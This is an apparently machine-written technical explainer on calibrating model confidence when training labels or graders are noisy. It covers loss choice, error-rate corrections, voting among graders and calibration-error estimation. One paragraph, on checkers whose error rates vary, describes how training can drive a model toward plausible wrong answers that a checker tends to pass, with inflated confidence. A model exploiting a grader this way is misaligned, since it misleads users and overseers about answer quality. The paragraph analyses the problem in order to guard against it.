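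Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the general result. They call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant for every prediction. A symmetric loss tolerates uniform noise at any rate below (K − 1)/K when there are K possible labels, which is 1/2 for a right-or-wrong label. They define a loss as tolerant if a model trained with it on noisy labels misclassifies as often as one trained on clean labels. The theorem therefore covers the model's choice between "right" and "wrong" but not the probability it reports.

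In fact, no symmetric loss can protect the probability of a right-or-wrong label. Let ℓ(q) be the loss for a right answer and C − ℓ(q) the loss for a wrong one. The expected loss is

(2p − 1)ℓ(q) + (1 − p)C

For every p above 1/2, the best confidence is therefore the same value, the one that minimizes ℓ. The property that makes the loss robust also keeps the best confidence from varying with p in this range. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a method for turning other losses into symmetric ones. Such losses may train good classifiers, but for right-or-wrong labels they all have this limitation.

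Predicting 0 or 1 minimises the expected absolute error against labels. Ghosh and colleagues write in an appendix that the true probabilities minimise the absolute error, which could mislead readers because the error there is the distance to the true probabilities, which training never observes.

### How much the robustness is worth

With symmetric flips, squared loss should also leave the right-or-wrong classification unchanged, since 0.74 and 0.26 fall on the same sides of 1/2 as 0.9 and 0.1. In practice, absolute loss can still have an advantage. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on corrupted labels and tested them on clean ones. Their dataset closest to right-or-wrong marking was IMDb, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. The test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

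| Training labels flipped | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| 15% | 85.0 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| 30% | 73.5 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

The calculations above assume unlimited data, but a network trained on limited data can fit individual wrong labels. Absolute loss probably reduces this fitting because its slope in q has the same size for every label, while the slope of squared loss is steepest for labels that contradict the prediction. The constant slope may also reduce accuracy when labels are clean. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on RCV1, a set of news articles, accuracy without label noise was 87.3% with absolute loss and 90.1% with squared loss. They also warn that training with absolute loss can be slow. They measured only accuracy, so their experiments don't show how either loss affects confidence.

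Averaging over repeated attempts removes absolute loss's protection against flipped labels. If the model attempts a question many times and the target is the share of attempts that pass, both the mean and the median of that share are close to r. For p = 0.9 and 20% flips, absolute and squared loss then both lead the model to learn a confidence of about 0.74. DCPO's mixed target removes only part of the protection. For an answer with p = s = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the flips lower the best confidence from 0.95 to 0.87.

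### Lopsided errors change the verdict

Checkers often make one kind of error more than the other. For example, literal text-matching tends to reject too many correct answers, while some judges accept too many wrong ones.

With a lenient judge (α = 0.2, β = 0), an answer with p = 0.4 passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Because a pass is more likely than a fail, expected absolute loss is lowest at a confidence of 1, even though the answer is probably wrong. Expected squared loss is lowest at 0.52, which is also on the wrong side of 1/2 but only 0.12 too high.

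| Probability of correctness (p) | Squared loss, α = β = 0.2 | Absolute loss, α = β = 0.2 | Squared loss, α = 0.2, β = 0 | Absolute loss, α = 0.2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |

The earlier argument fails because the noise now shrinks the loss by different factors. The factor is 1 − 2β for correct answers and 1 − 2α for wrong ones, here 1 and 0.6, so the training pays too little attention to wrong answers. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculate where the verdict switches:

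p = (1/2 − α)/(1 − α − β)

For the lenient judge, the switch moves from 0.5 to 0.375, so minimizing absolute loss leads to full confidence in every answer whose probability of being correct is between those values, even though each is more likely wrong than right. For a strict checker with α = 0 and β = 0.2, the switch moves to 0.625. If a judge passes half of all wrong answers and fails no correct ones, the switch is at 0, and minimizing absolute loss leads to full confidence in every answer that has any chance of being right.

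Ghosh and colleagues prove that absolute loss tolerates lopsided label errors if the lowest achievable loss on clean labels is zero. For confidence, that condition requires that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones with certainty, so every p is 0 or 1 and there is no uncertainty to estimate.

### A decision encoder trained on wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how wrong labels affect accuracy and confidence. They fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a ticket, and assigns a probability to each option. Its confidence is the probability of its top option. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and their labels. The researchers replaced some of these labels with wrong ones and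 tested each model on 1,065 items whose labels they left unchanged.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | +6.6 | 0.070 |
| 10% replaced at random | 86.7% | −4.6 | 0.064 |
| 20% replaced at random | 83.5% | −12.3 | 0.131 |
| 40% replaced at random | 78.1% | −24.3 | 0.244 |
| 20% replaced with a confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 | 0.089 |

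It took much less label noise to change the model's confidence than to detectably change its accuracy. Replacing 10% of labels hardly changed accuracy but shifted the gap between confidence and accuracy by 11 points. ECE still fell slightly, because it measures only the size of the gap and the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

The size of the shift roughly fits a model that has learned how often the corrupted labels agree with its choice. Most questions have between 3 and 12 options, so a random replacement rarely makes a wrong choice look right. Given each run's accuracy and actual share of replaced labels, such a model's mean confidence would be about 79%, 67–69% and 48–52% at the three levels of random noise. The observed figures were all a little higher, at 82%, 71% and 54%, perhaps because the same training made the model overconfident on clean labels.

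The last row of the table is closer to the errors of a real grader. The researchers substituted the wrong option that had the highest average probability under the clean models (the confusable option), rather than a random one. This lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random replacements at the same rate. A second language model that labelled the test items independently disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. In about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it picked the confusable option, so real labellers' mistakes are probably not spread evenly across the wrong options.

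The study is limited evidence about squared and absolute loss. Khan and Misri trained each noisy model only once, on a task with many options instead of a right-or-wrong label, and the trainer uses its own calibration-aware loss instead of either of these. The trainer also sets the model's temperatures, which sharpen or flatten the probabilities, on a held-back slice of the training data with the same share of wrong labels. Some of the underconfidence may come from that step instead of the main training, and no run tests the two steps separately.

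### Correcting for known error rates

If α and β are known, a developer who trained with squared loss can recover p by inverting the formula:

p = (r − α)/(1 − α − β)

With 20% flips, a confidence of 0.74 becomes 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. For the lenient judge, 0.52 becomes 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. A confidence below α gives a negative number, which the developer can raise to 0. No such correction can recover p from a model at the optimum of absolute loss, because its confidences are all 0 or 1.

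Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss during training instead. Write ℓ₁ for the loss at confidence q if the answer is right and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is wrong. The corrected loss is

- after a pass: [(1 − α)ℓ₁ − βℓ₀]/(1 − α − β)
- after a fail: [(1 − β)ℓ₀ − αℓ₁]/(1 − α − β)

Averaged over the checker's errors, the corrected loss equals the loss against the true label. For squared loss, the correction amounts to replacing the checker's mark Y (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with the target (Y − α)/(1 − α − β), where α is the probability that a wrong answer passes and β is the probability that a correct answer fails. If both error rates are 20%, the target is 1.33 for a pass and −0.33 for a fail. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct then passes 74% of the time, so its targets average 0.9.

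The correction also works for absolute loss, but it recovers only the clean optimum. With the lenient judge, an answer with p = 0.4 would again get a confidence of 0 instead of 1. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting passes and fails differently has the same effect on the verdict. For this judge, the weights are 0.4 for passes and 0.6 for fails.

The correction increases the target's variance to r(1 − r)/(1 − α − β)². For p = 0.9 and 20% flips, this is 0.53, compared with 0.09 for a true label, so a developer needs about six times as many marks for the same precision. With 40% flips, the developer needs nearly 70 times as many. If α + β = 1, passes are equally common among right and wrong answers, so no correction can help.

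*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) applies the same idea to the correctness reward in RLVR. One correction makes the reward unbiased. Another reweights the updates so that their average points in the direction that true labels would give, and it requires only the false-fail rate. Both improved reasoning, and the second was more stable under heavier noise. The right update direction is enough for learning to answer, but a confidence also has to reach the right level, which requires knowing both error rates.

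### Estimating a judge's error rates

The usual way to estimate α and β is to have people mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. The estimate of α is the share of wrong answers that the judge passed, and that of β is the share of correct answers that it failed. Lee and colleagues put these estimates into the inverted formula to correct a model's average accuracy. Rogan and Gladen introduced this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The sample can contain a different share of correct answers from the test data, as long as α and β are the same in both. This is useful in training, where accuracy changes over time.

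A small trusted sample leaves considerable uncertainty about accuracy. Suppose a judge has α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 and passes 60% of answers, so the true accuracy is 50%. With 100 wrong and 100 correct answers in the trusted sample, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if the judge marks unlimited further answers. The 200 human marks alone would give a margin of about 7 points. The judge's marks are worth using for estimating accuracy only when its error rates are lower. They may still be needed for training, since 200 labels are rarely enough to teach a model which answers to trust.

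Correction can also make results worse. Lee and colleagues used language models as judges to rank six chatbots and compared the rankings with human preferences over 100 random splits of the data. When they set aside 10% of the human labels to estimate the judges' error rates, correction raised the share of fully correct rankings from 0% to 37% with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, but lowered it from 86% to 46% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's uncorrected rankings were already good, and noise in the estimated error rates did more harm than the judge's bias. With 40% of the labels set aside, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

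Some methods estimate a single accuracy for each judge, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) does from a labelled sample when combining many judges' votes. A single accuracy cannot show that a judge makes one kind of error more often than the other. If half the answers in the sample are right, the lenient judge with α = 0.2 and β = 0 is 90% accurate, which a single-accuracy model would represent as α = β = 0.1. Inverting the formula with those rates turns 0.52 into 0.525 instead of 0.4. Li's method can reduce such errors by also fitting a curve from the combined score to the trusted labels, much like Platt scaling. A developer could do the same with a confidence trained on noisy marks, without estimating α and β.

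### When error rates vary by question

All these formulas assume that α and β are the same for every question. Suppose instead that a judge never fails a correct answer, but passes 40% of wrong answers on half the questions, perhaps those with long answers, and none on the other half. If p is 0.4 for every question, the pass rates are 0.64 and 0.40. Correcting both with the average false-pass rate of 0.2 gives confidences of 0.55 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.4, so the estimate of average accuracy is right, but every confidence is wrong by 0.15.

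A predictor that couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart would do better here, because it would learn the average pass rate of 0.52, which the correction turns into exactly 0.4. The more capable predictor does worse because it has learned to recognise where the judge makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. This requires enough human marks in each group.

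Variation in the checker's error rate is more dangerous when the model is also learning to answer, because the model can choose answers that the checker tends to pass. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the checker always judges it correctly. Another has only a 40% chance of being right, but is plausible enough that the checker passes it half the time when it is wrong. Its pass rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. RLCR's best expected reward is the square of the pass rate, which is 0.49 for the plausible answer and 0.36 for the better one, so training favours the worse answer and teaches the model to give it 70% confidence. If the model seldom wrote such answers before training, error rates estimated then would not reveal the problem, so the trusted sample has to include answers from the current model.

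## Graders who disagree: average, median and majority vote

Developers often ask several graders, human or model, to judge the same answer. Suppose five graders score an answer 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The mean grade is 0.6 and the median is 0.7, so training on the five grades leads to a confidence of 0.6 under squared loss and 0.7 under absolute loss. Absolute loss leads to the median only if the developer compares the confidence with each grade separately. If the developer averages the grades first, both losses lead to 0.6.

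### When the median is the better estimate

The median is usually better when all the graders are estimating the same value and a few make gross errors. The 0 might come from someone who read the wrong answer, or from software that failed to find a grade in a judge's reply. Whatever the fifth grade is, the median stays between 0.7 and 0.8, while the mean can fall anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

Adding graders does not stop stray grades from distorting the mean. Suppose 90% of grades are spread evenly between 0.65 and 0.85, and 10% are stray zeros. In a very large panel, the mean is 0.675 and the median is about 0.74, much closer to 0.75, the centre of the other grades.

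The statistician Francis Galton argued for using the median when juries assess damages, because the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*). But Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* notes that the median has a larger probable error than the average when the observations are careful. If the errors are normally distributed, a large panel needs about 57% more graders for the median to be as precise as the average.

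### When the median discards information

Suppose three graders give an answer 0.9 and two give it 0.1 because they understood the question differently. The median is 0.9, the same as if all five had given 0.9. If one of the three switches to 0.1, the median drops to 0.1, while the mean moves only from 0.58 to 0.42. The mean depends on how many graders are on each side, but a reader can't tell from either number that the graders were split.

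The median can also mislead when opinion is skewed. Suppose seven of ten graders give one piece of advice 0.9, and the other three give it 0.2 because it fails for people in their situation. All ten give another piece of advice 0.8. The first has a higher median (0.9 against 0.8) but a lower mean (0.69 against 0.8). If the grades measure how well the advice serves each person, the second serves people better on average.

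### The Huber loss

The Huber loss is a compromise between the two losses. With a threshold a, which the developer chooses, it is

- ½(q − T)² if |q − T| is at most a
- a|q − T| − ½a² if |q − T| is larger

A grade's influence on the best confidence therefore grows with its distance from that confidence up to a, as under squared loss, and stays constant beyond a, as under absolute loss. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, Huber (1992) developed estimators of this kind for normal data with some contamination.

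Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the value that minimises the expected loss the Huber mean and describes it as the midpoint of a central interval of length 2*a*. The Huber mean approaches the median as *a* shrinks and the mean as *a* grows. For the five grades above, it takes these values.

| Threshold (a) | Best confidence |
|---|---|
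| Close to 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the best confidence is higher than both the mean and the median, so the Huber mean does not always lie between them. Here that is an advantage, because it brings the confidence closer to 0.75, the average of the four agreeing grades. The stray grade still affects the result, but raising it from 0 to 0.3 would not change the best confidence at this threshold.

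Taggart explains why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose Huber loss for temperature forecasts. The bureau judged that the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, but would also prefer a 9°C error and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Squared error matches only the first preference and absolute error only the second, while Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C matches both.

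With right-or-wrong labels, minimizing the Huber loss does not always give a confidence equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. If p is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.2, the confidence that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.91. The loss recovers every p only if the threshold is at least 1, and then it is just half the squared loss.

### A majority vote is a median

When an odd number of graders each pass or fail an answer, the median vote is always the majority vote. If three of five graders pass an answer, the sorted votes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the middle vote is 1. Galton (1907) drew the same link for numerical estimates. He argued that a ballot must settle on the median, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

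Voting before training therefore builds a median into the target, even if the developer then uses squared loss. Suppose each of five graders independently passes an answer with probability 0.7. The chance that at least three pass it is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Squared loss thus learns 0.84 from voted labels and 0.7 from individual votes.

| Target | Best confidence, squared loss | Best confidence, absolute loss |
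|---|---|---|
| One grader's vote | 0.70 | 1 |
| Share of the five who pass it | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.84 | 1 |

Larger panels push the voted figure further from 0.7. With 25 graders, it is 0.98.

### Is the disagreement error or ambiguity?

Moving from 0.7 to 0.84 is a correction if the answer is right and the 30% of graders who fail it are wrong. Suppose each grader is correct 70% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, and an answer has a 90% chance of being right. A model trained with squared loss learns to report a confidence of 0.66 from single votes, 0.77 from majorities of five and 0.89 from majorities of 25. Voting removes grading errors that the developer would otherwise have to correct using estimated error rates.

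A majority vote improves on a single grader only if most graders are right about the answer. If only 30% of graders notice a subtle flaw in a proof, each grader passes it with probability 0.7, and a majority vote of five independent graders raises the confidence in the wrong proof to 0.84.

The graders' mistakes must also be largely independent, which is doubtful for panels of language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. With the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to about 2.7. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even less independence, and little benefit from adding judges beyond five. If five judges always voted alike, the majority would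 pass the answer 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Alternatively, the disagreement may be real, since people can reasonably differ about whether a comment is offensive or which of two essays is better. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that for ambiguous data the distribution of annotations is the ground truth, and that collapsing it to a single label forces a model to be falsely confident. On this view, p is the chance that a randomly chosen grader would pass the answer, which is 0.7. A value of 0.84 is therefore too high, and a larger panel would increase the error.

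The right number therefore depends on what the user wants to predict. It is 0.7 for one person's reaction and 0.84 for the decision of a five-member panel. If the graders are voting on a matter of fact, both may be wrong. To investigate why graders disagree, a developer can give them more time and information, which should make mistakes rarer but leave differences in values or interpretation. Keeping the individual votes allows the developer to use either one person's reaction or the panel's decision as the target.

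### Calibration when annotators disagree

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured how voted labels affect classifier calibration. They focused on temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature to an already trained model. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, points out that the usual justification for this method assumes each input has a single definite label.

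In a small artificial example, annotators split 70/30 on one of three clusters of points. Fitting the temperature to majority-vote labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011. But against labels from randomly chosen annotators, the ECE rose from 0.063 to 0.096, which a developer who checked only the majority-vote labels would have missed.

The main experiments used four datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgments of whether one sentence follows from the other for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin conditions, and the researchers simulated nine annotators per image for the first and five for the second. The table gives the ECE against randomly drawn annotations for one of the two models tested on each dataset. The last three columns all use a temperature fitted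 with log loss and differ only in the labels used to fit it.

| Dataset | No calibration | Voted labels | One random annotation | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| ISIC 2019 | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.346 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

One randomly drawn annotation per example came within 0.6 percentage points of the full distribution for all eight combinations of dataset and model. The noise in single labels averages out over thousands of examples, as it does in success rates over repeated attempts. It would also average out under squared loss, but not under absolute loss.

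A more flexible calibrator did not make up for using voted labels as the target. On ChaosNLI, a method that fits a matrix of parameters had an ECE of 0.116 with voted labels and 0.026 with the full distribution. On CIFAR-10H, the error of temperature scaling with voted labels rose with the number of annotators per image, as the step from 0.84 to 0.98 would suggest.

When only the majority-vote labels are available, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them according to the model's average uncertainty. This lowered ECE by 9–77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The reduction was smallest where the model's uncertainty poorly predicted how much the annotators disagreed.

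The size of these gains depends on treating the annotators' distribution as the truth. That is reasonable for ChaosNLI, where people interpret sentences differently. But a blurry photograph in CIFAR-10H still shows one particular animal, and a biopsy can often identify a skin lesion. Estimating the probability of the actual diagnosis requires labels from biopsies, because neither the vote nor the spread of opinion provides it. The simulated annotators' disagreement also depended only on the type of lesion, not on how difficult the image was.

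One annotation per example is also enough partly because temperature scaling fits only one number. It can correct the general level of confidence without learning which images people disagree about. In the CIFAR-10H row of the table, replacing voted labels with random annotations cut ECE by two-thirds, but the average squared error against each image's distribution fell only from 0.112 to 0.111.

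In an experiment with older language models, these two standards gave opposite results. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used a dataset in which about 40 people had guessed the next word of each passage. Measured against the word in the original text, GPT-2 had a lower ECE than a sample of the human guesses, 0.02 compared with 0.11. But its probabilities were further from the distribution of other people's guesses, at an average distance of 0.64 compared with 0.42 for the human sample.

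### Training graders to predict the split

A language model that acts as a grader can report the expected split of opinion instead of a verdict. Its output probabilities already contain some of this information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of a judge's distribution over grades consistently worked better than its most probable grade. They also found that asking the judge to reason first can narrow the distribution, which often makes its judgments worse. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains the judge's distribution to match that of human ratings.

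Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained graders to state the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer the second of two responses. They compared two ways of using 50,000 votes. One used ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts to fine-tune the grader to write the share of votes for the second response. The other used one vote on each of 50,000 prompts to train the grader by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (q − Y)², where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. Unlike RLCR, the reinforcement learning method needs no separate reward for correctness, because the grader cannot change the responses it is judging.

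The researchers tested the graders on 1,000 further prompts with ten votes each. The mean squared differences from the vote shares were as follows.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning on vote shares (better of two versions) | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| Single votes, squared-loss reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
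| Single votes, log-loss reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Single votes with squared loss did best for both models. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the wider variety of prompts, but the two methods also train the grader differently. Fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce the digits of the vote share and gives no credit for a close number. Temperature scaling was also competitive for Gemma, with a slightly lower ECE than the squared-loss reward (0.083 against 0.088).

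The votes in these experiments came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the researchers prompted with randomly chosen personas, so the graders learned one model's simulation of human disagreement. The researchers also tested the graders on PandaLM, where three human experts had judged each pair of responses. Gemma trained with the squared-loss reward agreed with the experts' majority on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But agreement with a majority depends only on which side of 1/2 the grader's probability falls, so these results don't show whether the stated probabilities match the split among real people.

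## Measuring calibration error on a test set

Absolute loss on single labels rewards the wrong confidence. L1 calibration error also uses an absolute value, but it averages the labels before comparing them with the confidence. For the model that is right on 70 of 100 answers given at 70% confidence, the absolute loss is 0.42 but the L1 calibration error is 0. If the model gave all 100 answers at 100% confidence, its absolute loss would fall to 0.30, but its L1 calibration error would rise to 0.30.

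Let A(q) be the accuracy of all answers given with confidence q. Averaging over the model's answers, the two calibration errors are

- L1: the mean of |q − A(q)|
- L2: the mean of (q − A(q))²

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) takes the square root of the L2 version of calibration error, which puts it in the same units as the confidence.

Concentrating the same total miscalibration in fewer answers raises the L2 error but not the L1 error. Suppose one model's confidence is 0.1 too high on every answer, while another's is 0.5 too high on a fifth of its answers and right on the rest. The L1 error is 0.1 for both. The L2 error is 0.01 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, or 0.10 and 0.22 after taking the square root.

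### Computing ECE

An evaluator has to estimate A(q) from a limited number of labels, and few answers may share the same confidence. ECE therefore groups answers with similar confidences into bins. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) gives the usual calculation.

1. Divide the answers into bins by confidence.
2. For each bin, calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy.
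3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

Here is an example with 200 answers in three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

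The ECE is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175. Squaring the gaps before averaging gives an L2 error of 0.031.

Over all 200 answers, mean confidence is 0.825 and accuracy is 0.75. The difference, 0.075, is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence in the lowest bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the other two. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, suggest reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately. Here, overconfidence contributes 0.125 to the ECE and underconfidence contributes 0.05.

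Evaluators commonly use 15 equal-width bins, which leaves the lower bins almost empty when most confidences are high. Penso prefers adaptive ECE, which sets the bin boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of answers.

### Sampling noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose a bin holds 50 answers, each with a confidence of 80% and an 80% chance of being right. On average 40 are right, but the number varies by chance, so the measured accuracy differs from 80% by about 4.5 percentage points on average. ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so bins with too high an accuracy do not cancel out bins with too low an accuracy.

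Smaller bins increase the expected ECE even when a model is calibrated. ConfidenceBench has 200 questions. If a calibrated model answered them all with about 80% confidence, and an evaluator divided them into ten bins of 20, the expected ECE would be about 0.07.

The squared gap is easier to correct. For a bin of n answers with confidence q and true accuracy A, its expected value is

(q − A)² + A(1 − A)/n

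This is the formula for the success rate over repeated attempts, with the answers in the bin in place of the attempts. In the bin of 50 answers, noise adds 0.16/50 = 0.0032 to the squared gap. It would add the same amount if the model had stated 60% or 95%.

The amount that noise adds to the measured absolute gap depends on the true gap. If the true accuracy is 80%, noise adds about 0.045 when the model states 80% confidence, about 0.012 when it states 85%, and nothing when it states 100%. An evaluator would need to know the true gap to work out how much to subtract.

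The debiased estimator that Kumar and colleagues analyse, which comes from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of the noise from each squared gap. If Â is the measured accuracy of a bin, the corrected squared gap is

(q − Â)² − Â(1 − Â)/(n − 1)

The correction is right on average when every answer in a bin has the same confidence. In the three-bin example, it lowers the L2 error from 0.031 to 0.028. With 20 bins, the correction would matter much more, because the noise in the total grows in proportion to the number of bins.

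Kumar and colleagues prove that the uncorrected estimate needs labels roughly in proportion to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs them in proportion to the square root of that number. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the labels needed by about 100 without the correction and by 10 with it. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the corrected estimates were closer to the error measured on the full evaluation set, especially with many bins or few labels. They also propose a correction for ECE that worked well in experiments, but they give no guarantee that it will.

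### How certain is the estimate?

The corrected estimate can still be slightly above or below zero by chance for a calibrated model, and its size alone does not show whether a model is miscalibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) calculated the corrected estimate for image classifiers and found that the values were usually very small and had no clear relation to the results of a formal test for miscalibration.

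Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, derive an interval for the L2 error. The usual method of adding and subtracting a margin fails because, as the number of test answers n grows, the random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a miscalibrated model but faster for a calibrated one. Their method allows for both cases and includes zero in the interval only if the estimate is small enough.

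Suppose a model is 70% accurate but states 80% confidence on every one of 1,000 answers. If the estimated L2 error equals its true value of 0.01, their formulas give a 95% interval of about 0.005 to 0.016. Taking square roots gives a range of about 0.07 to 0.13 for the gap between confidence and accuracy, so even 1,000 labels leave considerable uncertainty about its size.

Many papers compute confidence intervals for calibration error with the bootstrap, which recalculates the error on random resamples of the test set. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true error less often than they should, especially when that error was small. Their own intervals require accuracy to vary smoothly with confidence and the number of bins to grow at a suitable rate with the size of the test set. An interval that includes zero means only that the data cannot distinguish the model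 from a calibrated one, which can easily happen with a miscalibrated model when the test set is small.

### Errors that bins hide

Binning can also make the calibration error look too small. Suppose a bin from 0.7 to 0.9 contains equal numbers of answers with confidences of 0.75 and 0.85. The answers at 0.75 are right 90% of the time, and those at 0.85 are right 70% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its gap is zero, although every confidence in it is wrong by 0.15.

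Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the calibration error and can hide almost all of it. They tested an image classifier on ImageNet after recalibrating it with Platt scaling. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Narrower bins hide less of the error but make the estimate noisier.

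Models that state their confidence in words or digits often avoid this trade-off because they use only a few values. An evaluator can then group the answers by exact confidence, without averaging different confidences together. Probes and token probabilities produce continuous values, so they still need bins or another way to combine similar confidences.

No method can measure the calibration error of continuous confidences without further assumptions. If every answer has a different confidence, the evaluator sees only one label at each value. Suppose all the confidences are close to 0.5. Labels from a calibrated model would look the same as labels from a model whose accuracy jumps unpredictably between 0 and 1 from one confidence to the next. The L2 error is 0 for the first model and about 0.25 for the second, so any estimate must be wrong by at least about 0.125 for one of them, however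 large the test set. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a general version of this result.

Accuracy is unlikely to jump around like this in practice. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on how much accuracy rises and falls in total as confidence goes from 0 to 1. This total is at most 1 if accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The paper uses the limit to calculate an upper bound on the L1 error that holds with a chosen probability for a finite test set. A developer needs such a bound to certify that the error is small.

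If a developer is unwilling to make that assumption, Ciosek and colleagues suggest adding a small random amount to each confidence. This mixes answers with similar confidences, so accuracy has to change gradually with confidence. The bound then applies to the altered confidences, so the developer would have to give those to users. In their experiments, adding the random amounts barely affected the classifiers' performance.

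### Estimating calibration error without bins

Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and compares neighbours. If q₍ᵢ₎ and Z₍ᵢ₎ are the confidence and correctness of the i-th answer in this order, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ (Z₍ᵢ₎ − q₍ᵢ₎)(Z₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − q₍ᵢ₊₁₎)

where the sum runs over the n − 1 pairs of neighbours. Suppose two answers both have confidence q and accuracy A. Each error Z − q averages A − q, and chance affects the two answers independently, so the product averages (A − q)². Squaring a single error would add A(1 − A), the chance term that debiasing has to remove.

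On average, rankECE is no higher than the true L2 error. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the rankECE paper's result implies that this average is at most 3/n too low, or 0.003 for 1,000 answers. But the estimate is noisy because it uses only neighbouring pairs. For 1,000 answers from a calibrated model with confidences near 80%, its standard deviation is about 0.005, compared with about 0.0007 for the debiased estimator with ten equal bins, which compares all pairs within each bin. Avoiding bins is therefore most useful when accuracy may vary a lot within each bin.

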